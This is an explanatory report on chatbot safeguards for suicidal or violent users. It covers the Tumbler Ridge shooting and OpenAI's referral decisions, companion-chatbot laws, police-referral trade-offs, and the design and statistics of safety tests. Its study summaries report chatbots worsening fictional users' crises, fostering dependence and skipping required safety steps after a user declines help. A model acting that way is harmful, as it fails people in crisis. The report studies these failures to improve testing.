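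### Human review

A person reads what the classifier has flagged before an alert or a referral to the police. OpenAI's reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the account or pass it on for a deeper investigation, where staff assess the risk against structured criteria. Users can appeal against a ban.

Reviewers can recognise a film script or a dark joke that a classifier has wrongly flagged, so review makes the stronger measures less likely to harm people who pose no threat. But review takes time and lets strangers read conversations that the user may have thought were private. OpenAI says it restricts reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality.

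The reviewers' judgement depends on the threshold the company gives them. For violence, OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In August 2025 it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, but in September Sam Altman wrote that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to reach the parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm. Anthropic's published protocol doesn't mention the police. It refers only to internal procedures for concerns that reach the company in other ways, such as a report from another user.

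The police can also ask a company for user data. Under its policy for law enforcement, OpenAI (2025) may release data when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the data is necessary to prevent it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026. These requests came from officials who already had some reason for concern, so the figure doesn't measure how often OpenAI contacts the authorities on its own initiative.

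### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home and then six people at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's automated system had flagged the account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities" (Associated Press, *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago*, 2026). Reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had banned the account but had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Some employees had urged the company to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation recounted in Mother Jones' *ChatGPT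 helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026).

Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT. Mother Jones reviewed material from her chat history and reports that she repeatedly discussed firearms between June 2025 and February 2026, and also discussed suicide and mass shootings. In September 2025 she wrote about a gun she called her own. OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered her second account only after her name became public. It then gave that account to the police.

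OpenAI was also slow to speak up after the attack. The following day, its representatives attended a prearranged meeting with British Columbia officials and did not mention the shooter, according to TVN24's *OpenAI nie powiadomiło policji. Teraz rząd szykuje kroki prawne*, which cites The Canadian Press. The day after the meeting, the company asked to be put in touch with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the force confirmed the contact once the ban had become public. Altman apologised in the town's newspaper in April.

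In June 2025, the system flagged a danger and people reviewed it. The failures came afterwards, when the company decided against a referral and then missed the second account. A better classifier alone would not have changed the decision against a referral.

### What OpenAI changed, and whether it would be enough

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in the chat. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 under the new criteria. It also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the thresholds of its automated systems.

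It is unclear when the new criteria took effect. O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months" before her letter of 26 February. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If they took effect before the shooting, the banned account may have met OpenAI's criteria for a referral without anyone checking it against them. To avoid this, a company would need to review the cases it dismissed under the old threshold whenever it lowers that threshold.

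The federal AI minister's office said in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* that OpenAI has since reviewed past cases and is in direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre. The office said it would be "premature" to call these steps sufficient. The Canadian AI Safety Institute is reviewing the company's practices.

OpenAI's policy still uses the word "imminent", which is a poor fit for planned violence. School attacks are rarely sudden, and this one was eight months away when the system flagged the account. A reviewer could have correctly judged that nothing was about to happen and still missed the danger. Waiting until an attack is imminent also leaves the police the least time to find the person. A threshold based on how serious and specific the signs are would work better for violence than one based on how soon the attack might come, though it would also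 mean reporting more people to the police who were never going to act.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. According to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, the province alleges negligence and a defective product, and claims that one call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy". Survivors and witnesses are bringing their own suits. No one can test the province's claim now. A call in June 2025 would have given the police a name and a reason to visit, but they might have found nothing they could act on, and she would still have had eight months before the attack. The police would have found it harder to dismiss a second call in the autumn, with evidence that she had a gun.

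Much of the record has been in dispute. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI went to court in October to challenge an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that the company has since lost a bid to keep the chat logs secret. The logs should help show how much the shooter's later messages revealed.

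### What the law requires

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's followed in January 2026 under the name SB 243. Both apply to chatbots that can sustain something like a personal relationship with a user, and lawyers can dispute whether a general-purpose chatbot fits that description. The two laws overlap a good deal:

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
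| Crisis protocol | The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm that a user expresses, and refer the user to crisis services | The operator must have a protocol against producing content about suicide or self-harm, which includes a referral when a user expresses such thoughts, and must publish its details |
| Reminders | At least every three hours, that the user is not talking to a human | At least every three hours for users the operator knows to be minors, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human |
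| Reporting | None | From July 2027, a yearly count of crisis referrals and a description of the protocols |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for damages |

Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026 that also require a crisis protocol.

Current chatbots can meet the standard set by the New York and California laws and still fail the user. Nearly every first reply in the tests by Nepal and colleagues would have satisfied the laws' core requirement. The chatbots differed after the user declined, and neither law specifies what should happen then. Anthropic's protocol says that Claude should stay supportive and encourage human contact, but it also gives no further step for a user who refuses.

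Under both laws, the referral also depends on what the user expresses. The woman with the dog expressed no suicidal thought when she asked for her advert, so probably neither law would require a response to her three messages together. A court or the attorney general might in time interpret New York's requirement of reasonable efforts at detection to include cues spread across several messages.

California's yearly reports will give the public its first official counts of crisis referrals. But a company that shows the same person a banner 50 times will report more referrals than a company whose chatbot persuades him to call his brother on the first evening. Lawmakers could also ask operators to report how many users opened a helpline link, which would reveal little about any individual.

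Neither crisis requirement covers violence towards others, and neither law requires a chatbot company to call the police. British Columbia's attorney general has asked the Canadian government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies and the people who run them can be held accountable for what their systems do. That change would punish companies after an attack and might make them more cautious, but it wouldn't specify which accounts reviewers should refer to the police.

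### Privacy and the fear of disclosure

Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues against responding to Tumbler Ridge with a law that requires companies to report worrying conversations. Such a law would give companies a reason to report almost anything, because they could be penalized for missing a dangerous case but not for reporting hundreds of harmless people.

US law requires online companies to report images of child sexual abuse when they find them, and OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. These images are themselves illegal, and software can match many of them against a database of known images. A similar duty to report violence would be harder to apply, because writing about a shooting is usually legal and the same words may come from a novelist, a frightened student or a person planning an attack.

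Surveillance may also stop people from confiding in anyone. Many of the reluctant Koko users feared a call to the police. If alerts lead the people at highest risk to write less openly, a stronger safeguard could leave the system less to detect.

Consent answers part of this objection, because a user who has chosen his sister as his contact knows who may hear from ChatGPT and what the message will contain. Companies could be just as open about police referrals by stating when they would make one and publishing how often they do. O'Leary promised work on transparency about such reports. People might fear a police visit less if they knew that a company made few referrals, and only for threats to others.

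### Police visits and false alarms

A police visit can be dangerous for someone in a suicidal crisis. About a fifth of the people US police have shot dead since 2015 had a known mental illness, according to a Washington Post database. Most of those encounters involved neither a chatbot nor a welfare visit, so the figure doesn't measure the risk of a single referral, but it does explain why someone might stop talking when the police are mentioned. A visit can also end in handcuffs or a forced hospital stay, and the person may learn never to disclose suicidal thoughts again.

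OpenAI's reluctance to send the police to suicidal adults is therefore defensible, even though it means some people die whom a visit would have saved. It would be better to alert a trained mental health team than armed officers, but not every area has such a team, and a chatbot company often doesn't know where the user is.

In a planned attack, the people at risk don't know about the plan and have no say in the chatbot's decision. The danger to them, weighed against the danger of an unnecessary police visit, justifies a referral on weaker evidence than in a suicide case. But a wrong referral can send armed police to the home of someone who was writing fiction.

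False alarms are more acceptable when an alert goes to a contact the user has chosen than when it goes to the police. If a sister who has agreed to receive these alerts rings when nothing is wrong, the call is awkward but rarely harmful.

### When the user leaves

A user who dislikes a safeguard can open another chat or another company's chatbot. Anthropic lets users start a new chat as soon as Claude closes one. Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT after a ban, through what CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa, calls "various accounts".

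Having to start again may discourage some users, but opening a new chat takes only seconds. The new chat also lacks the context that revealed the danger, unless the system carries warnings across chats. Another company's chatbot won't have those warnings.

Banners, model switches and closed chats stop working when the user leaves the product. But if a message has already reached the man's sister, she can still ring him or drive over after he switches to another app.

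## How to test a late safeguard

A regulator, a hospital or a parent may have to decide whether to believe a company that calls its chatbot safe in long conversations. The evidence is usually a percentage. Its meaning depends on who played the user, how long the conversations ran, what counted as a safe reply and who did the grading. Testers have five main ways to put a chatbot into such a conversation:

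| Design | What the tester holds fixed | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted user | Every message the user sends | How a person would react to the chatbot's replies |
| Simulated user | The person's profile, history and aims | Reluctance and changes of mind that a language model plays badly |
| Clinician playing a user | The fictional client's story | Large numbers, very long conversations and real danger |
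| Continued real conversation | Everything up to the point where the model takes over | Whether the model would have got into that conversation by itself |
| Audit of live traffic | Nothing, though the product is the one people use | Dangers that nobody flagged, and comparison with other products |

The test designs that allow the fairest comparison between chatbots are also the least like real use. A company that reports only one kind of test leaves out evidence that another kind could provide.

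### Scripted users

The largest scripted test, *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, November 2025), started from 18 reported cases of serious harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 varied the user's age, gender and income to produce 2,160 scenarios, and then wrote messages in which each user got steadily worse. Four models answered every message, which gave 157,054 turns. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, graded 139,808 of the replies. It rated 53% as improving the user's situation, 37% as worsening it and the rest as making no difference.

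The models generally did better once the danger was explicit. Of the replies that weren't neutral, 52.1% helped at the earliest stage of distress and 65.4% at the fourth. Only the homicide scenarios had a fifth stage, and the models differed widely there. GPT-5 improved the situation in 92.1% of its replies, while a model popular for role-play worsened it in 86.5%.

The words "improved" and "worsened" overstate what the design can show. GPT-5 had written the user's messages in advance, so the user deteriorated whatever the chatbot answered, and even an excellent early reply could not prevent a later crisis. The grades are a language model's guesses about how the replies would affect a fictional user.

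GPT-5-mini also saw a description of the scenario but none of the earlier turns. The researchers chose this so that each reply would be judged on its own. This is a serious omission when testing a late safeguard, because the judge couldn't tell whether a reply reversed an earlier mistake or repeated a referral the user had just declined. GPT-5 also scored best on scenarios and messages it had written, and the judge was a related model. It may well have been the safest of the four, but using judges from other companies would make the result more convincing.

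### Simulated users

A simulated user can react to what the chatbot writes. VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), an open-source test from Spring Health, uses ten fictional adults who differ in suicide risk and in how openly they talk about it. An AI judge checks whether the chatbot detects the risk, asks about it directly, guides the person to human care, keeps the conversation supportive and respects the limits of AI.

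In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had clinicians grade 90 of these conversations, which were held with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and ran up to 20 turns. The clinicians faulted a chatbot for missing the risk in only 1.5% of ratings, so a company that reported only detection would have left out the main failure. In 53.3% of ratings, the clinicians saw a high potential for harm because the chatbot had not established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe.

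*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a teenager resists help. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about users aged 13 to 17, which the researchers expanded to 983 versions. They ran these on 18 chatbot models, producing 32,555 conversations of up to 20 turns. When a chatbot offered help, the software copied the conversation and continued one copy with a teenager who accepted and the other with a teenager who declined. Everything before the offer was identical, so any consistent difference between the two copies afterwards must come from the refusal.

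Declining help raised the rate at which chatbots encouraged dependence on themselves, or failed to reduce it, by 17.6 percentage points. A system prompt that gave the user's age and asked for extra care cut this effect to 1.6 points. Chatbots failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, with or without the prompt.

Nine of the models produced readable reasoning. When the reasoning mentioned a risk but did not plan every step the clinicians' criteria required, 58% of the replies failed, not much lower than the 66% that failed when the reasoning missed the risk entirely. Occasionally the reasoning mentioned the risk but included a decision to skip or delay a required step, and the reason given was almost always that the teenager had refused. This fits what Nepal and colleagues saw when users declined a referral, and suggests that some models treat a refusal as an instruction.

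*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* varied how committed the user was to suicide. Its judge rated each user message on a five-level scale from no risk to suicidal action, but the six simulated people were only ever thinking about or planning suicide. Researchers ran 960 conversations of 20 turns in the public versions of the chatbots.

GPT-5.5 did better when the danger was greater. It drew five or more warning flags in 23.3% of conversations with users who were thinking about suicide and in 10.0% with users who were planning it. Grok 4.3 did worse, with its rate rising from 65.0% to 100%. Rein and colleagues found almost no difference between stages on average across 25 models, but that average could hide opposite changes in individual products. The researchers warn that their judge may find more to flag when a crisis is explicit. That could explain part of Grok's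 rise, but it would also mean that GPT-5.5 improved more than its figures show.

Recognising the danger did not make a product safe. Grok 4.3 recognised the danger in 85.0% of conversations but still drew five or more flags in 82.5%. The safety rate also depends on how a safe conversation is defined. Claude Sonnet 5 drew at least one flag in 46.7% of its conversations but five or more in only 10.0%, so its safety rate is 53% if a safe conversation has no flags and 90% if it has fewer than five.

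All three tests stopped at about 20 turns. Zane Shamblin's last conversation ran for more than four hours, so a good score on any of these tests is weak evidence about a conversation like his.

### Clinicians playing users

A clinician playing a client can hint at a plan, hold something back and answer a question naturally, as the therapists did in Judd and colleagues' study. Mpathic also used role-plays like these, and models struggled most with subtle signs. mPACT, the company's set of psychologist-led tests, has one benchmark for suicide and another for eating disorders. Mpathic sells its services to AI laboratories, so it profits if the tests reveal problems it can help to fix, but it also has a reason not to embarrass its customers.

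Such tests are short because clinicians' time is expensive. If each turn took a minute, 430 conversations of 200 turns would take more than 1,400 hours.

### An audit of real conversations

Testing how a model continues real conversations avoids the need to invent users, and it revealed differences between Claude models that looked equally safe when tested on single messages. An audit goes further by examining what a product did for its users.

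*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) is an audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The users had agreed to let their data be used for research. In Ash, a language model writes the replies and a separate classifier displays a banner with crisis resources.

The researchers used another language model to check every conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and it flagged 800. Ash's classifier had already flagged 456 of them. Psychologists reviewed the rest and found real risk in 80. In 77 of those, Ash had given crisis resources in its own replies. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

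These results support using more than one layer. On its own, the classifier missed at least 15% of the conversations involving risk that the audit found. One user had a private code of symbols and colours for self-harm and its urgency, which few people writing a test would have invented. The classifier missed it, but the language model interpreted it correctly.

Ash's failure rates looked far worse on published test sets than in real use. It gave harmful answers to 0.4% of one set of prompts about suicide and self-harm, and to 10.0% when a follow-up message challenged its refusal. On another set, it answered 11.3% of suicide-related questions directly. In real use, 0.015% of conversations contained a risk and no crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that test sets may give inaccurate estimates of how a deployed system behaves.

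That may be true, but their figures measure different things. The test sets measured whether the model's answers were harmful or direct without its classifier. The audit checked whether the user had received crisis resources, so a conversation with a helpline number and bad advice would have passed. A direct answer is also not always a failure. Ash directly answered only 5% of the lowest-risk questions, which included requests for national statistics, while the GPT-5 models directly answered all of them.

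The choice of denominator matters even more:

| Three failures as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|
| All 20,000 conversations | 0.015% |
| The 800 that the language model flagged | 0.38% |
| The 80 with confirmed risk that the classifier missed | 3.75% |

Someone in danger needs to know how often the product fails people in danger. If all 456 conversations that the classifier caught involved real risk, it fails them in about 0.6% of cases. That is still a good result, but it is about 40 times the lowest figure.

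It is also a minimum, as the researchers say, because no clinician saw a conversation that the language model had failed to flag. All three failures came from the first half of the audit, when a flag in one of the four readings was enough to send a conversation to clinicians. In the second half, the researchers required flags in at least three.

Such a count can also miss an improvement that the user reports. In one of the three, the researchers recorded a failure because the user got no helpline number, but the user then left a comment saying that the urge to self-harm had gone away during the conversation.

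### Whether the simulated user is believable

A simulated user who gives in too easily makes a chatbot look better than it is. Bentley and colleagues asked clinicians to rate simulated users' suicide risk from the transcripts alone. The ratings matched the intended level 71.6% of the time, and 53 of the 59 mismatches were too low. The users' openness matched the instructions in only 36.5% of ratings. A test meant to include guarded, high-risk users may therefore include many who seem neither guarded nor high-risk. The clinicians also found the simulated users repetitive, and the developers have since given these users a memory of what they have already said.

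Testers can check whether simulated users accept help too readily by counting how many accept the first referral. In the Koko trial, only 21.8% of the people asked said they were very likely to try a crisis service. If most of the simulated users in a test immediately agree to call one, testers will learn little about people who decline.

Forcing the simulated user to refuse, as SAFE-Teen does, solves that problem but can create the opposite one, a user who never softens. Clinicians rated the model chosen to simulate SAFE-Teen's teenagers "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other five, but no teenagers checked the simulations.

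### Whether the grader is right

Researchers often report agreement between graders as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the VERA-MH study, the clinicians' alpha was 0.77. GPT-4o's alpha against the clinicians' majority view was 0.81. The higher figure does not show that GPT-4o grades better than a clinician, because the majority view of three clinicians is a steadier standard than one clinician's view. When the researchers counted GPT-4o as one more rater, the overall alpha was 0.76.

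In the same study, the judge missed 15 to 23% of the cases that clinicians considered highly harmful, depending on the model. Running the same judge again would mostly repeat these mistakes, because each model gave nearly the same ratings every time.

The clinicians all worked for Spring Health and had trained together, yet all three raters agreed on only 75% of the ratings. The most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". They disagreed most about how well the chatbot had guided the user to human care, which is also the hardest part of a late safeguard to get right. SAFE-Teen's clinicians came from more varied backgrounds, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was only 0.55.

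A high percentage of agreement can overstate how well a judge grades replies. SAFE-Teen's judge matched the clinicians' majority on 91% of items, but mostly because both agreed that a safety criterion did not apply. Only 58 items could be compared where a reply did need grading, and on those the judge's alpha was 0.66. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, six experts approved the definitions of harmful behaviour but did not check the judge's labels. Their approval suggests the definitions were sensible, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4, the judge, applied them correctly.

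Better instructions can settle some disagreements between clinicians about whether a reply is safe. Others reflect uncertainty about how hard to press a person who has said no, and a vote cannot resolve that. Testers could report the score twice, counting the disputed replies first as safe and then as unsafe, so that readers can see whether the chatbot passes both ways.

### Which product and which version

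Mock et al. and Archiwaranguprok et al. both tested models through the developer interface, without the consumer apps' banners, alerts and classifiers. SAFE-Teen's prompt alone cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, so a test without the product's own prompt may overstate how often the app fails. But Transluce's comparison gives no reason to assume that the app is safer. To find out, testers need to repeat part of the test in the app.

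Results also go out of date quickly. GPT-4o had left the consumer version of ChatGPT months before the VERA-MH study appeared in June 2026, and newer models have come out since GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the models in the companion test. An older study can still show that a method works, but readers should not assume that a newer model would score at least as well, because Anthropic has reported that some later models got worse at these conversations.

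Automated tests have an advantage because anyone can rerun them on a new version of a chatbot. VERA-MH's code is public, so companies can train their models to pass the test. SAFE-Teen withholds its full scenarios because some are too sensitive to publish, and withholding them also makes them harder to train on. A regulator could keep a private set of scenarios and run it after every major change to the model or its system prompt.

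### One test from start to finish

Suppose a company claims that its chatbot protects suicidal users as well at turn 100 as at turn 5. A test of this claim could vary four things:

| What varies | One half of the conversations | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| The user's commitment at the start | Weighing suicide, with no plan | Decided, with a plan |
| When the danger becomes plain | Turn 5 | Turn 100 |
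| The chatbot's earlier replies | Safe | Increasingly in agreement with the user's despair |
| The user's response to an offer of help | Accepts | Declines |

This makes 16 combinations. In the hardest one, a man who has already decided to die reveals it at turn 100, after the chatbot has spent the evening agreeing with him, and then declines help. The test would run as follows:

1. Clinicians write the scenarios. Each has a harmless twin, in which the user says similar things for an innocent reason, so that the test also counts false alarms.
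2. The testers write two histories for each scenario, with the same user messages but safe or unsafe replies. The longer histories contain more everyday talk but no extra signs of danger. Otherwise the test would confuse the length of a conversation with the amount of evidence in it.
3. The chatbot takes over at the message that makes the danger plain, and a simulated user continues for 20 more turns.
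4. When the chatbot first offers help, the software copies the conversation. The user accepts in one copy and declines in the other.
5. Two model judges from companies other than the chatbot's maker grade the replies. Clinicians grade a random sample, including conversations that both judges passed.

Some chatbots will never offer help, so their conversations will never reach the fourth step. The testers must count these conversations as failures. If they compared only the conversations that split in two, a chatbot could improve its score by not offering help in its worst ones.

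Each step towards safety needs its own outcome:

| Step | Outcome to record |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Number of turns before the chatbot asks directly about suicide |
| Withholding help | Whether any later reply assists with the plan |
| Pointing to people | Whether it names a service or person the user can reach that night |
| Responding to a refusal | Whether it asks what stands in the way or suggests a smaller step |
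| Staying on course | Whether all the remaining replies are safe |
| Alerting someone | Whether an alert goes out, and how many minutes it takes to arrive |
| Contact with a person | Whether the user speaks to someone |

The chatbot can produce the first five outcomes in an ordinary test. Testing the alert requires the finished product, test accounts and volunteers who agree to receive the messages. A simulated user can't produce the last outcome, because its "yes, I'll call her" is only text.

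Outsiders can run most of this test through a developer interface. They usually can't insert earlier replies into a consumer app, so the company would have to run that part of the test or give an independent tester access.

### How many conversations the test needs

Suppose the chatbot replies safely in 95% of conversations when the danger becomes plain at turn 5, and in 90% when it becomes plain at turn 100. The standard formula gives the number of conversations needed in each condition:

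n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 caps the risk of finding a nonexistent difference at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

Comparing turn 5 with turn 100 would take about 860 conversations, or 54 for each of the 16 combinations, because each factor divides the full set in half. Testing whether lateness harms committed users five points more than it harms others would take about four times as many, roughly 3,450.

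These numbers are correct only if the conversations are independent, and those that share a scenario are not. If a chatbot mishandles a story about a lost job once, it will probably mishandle the same story again. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is how alike those runs are, from 0 to 1. With ten runs per scenario and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the 430 becomes about 1,200.

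Extra runs cannot make up for having too few scenarios. With the same ρ, ten user profiles provide at most as much information as 50 independent conversations, even if the testers run each profile a thousand times. Testers can recover some of the loss by using every scenario in both conditions, because they can then compare results within each scenario.

Errors by the judge further increase the number of conversations needed. Suppose the judge catches 80% of unsafe conversations and wrongly flags 4% of safe ones, close to the rates implied for GPT-4o by the counts in Bentley and colleagues' study. True unsafe rates of 5% and 10% would then appear as 7.8% and 11.6%. Testers would need about 950 conversations per condition to detect this smaller gap, before any correction for shared scenarios. About half the conversations flagged in the safer condition would be false alarms.

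A test that finds no failures also needs a large sample. Finding none in 300 independent conversations rules out only failure rates above about 1%. If 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, 1% of them is 12,000 people.

### What no chatbot test can show

A chatbot could pass every part of this test without leading anyone to put off an attempt or call a friend. To find out whether it changes what people do, researchers have to follow real users, and they cannot ethically withhold help from some of them for comparison.

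Researchers can test a late safeguard by comparing two kinds of help for users who refuse a referral. The chatbot could repeat the referral or ask what is stopping the user from seeking help. Nobody knows which is better, so researchers can fairly assign users to one or the other at random. Everyone would still see the crisis number. Users would consent in advance, while they were well. A few hours after a crisis, the app would ask whether they had contacted anyone and whether they still intended to act. A trained person would respond to anyone who reported immediate danger, and an independent board could stop the trial.

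A large company could run such a trial. It would need about 1,200 people per group to detect a difference like the one in the Koko trial, where 20.5% of one group were known to have used a crisis service, compared with 16.1% of the other. Detecting a fall in suicidal behaviour like the one in the veterans' safety planning study would take about the same number.

OpenAI could test Trusted Contact without withholding it from anyone by inviting a random half of its adult users to nominate someone and leaving the feature open to the rest. If the invited group later had more contact with friends and family during crises, the invitation would probably be the reason. A company that introduces a new safeguard country by country could also choose the order at random and compare how many people reach a helpline in each country.

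Interviews could include people whom lawsuits leave out, those who stopped after a late warning. Researchers could ask people who received such a warning, whether or not they went on to attempt suicide, for permission to read their conversations and talk to them about that night. Their memories would be imperfect, and the study would still leave out those who died.

Deaths are much harder to study because they are rare even among people at risk. If one user in 1,000 in a high-risk group died by suicide within a year, and a safeguard prevented a fifth of those deaths, a trial would need about 350,000 people in each group and their consent to check death records. Only the largest companies have that many high-risk users.

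Planned attacks are rarer still, so no trial of this kind could show that a safeguard prevents them. Independent reviewers could instead examine every case that a company considered referring to the police, whether or not it did, and find out what happened afterwards.
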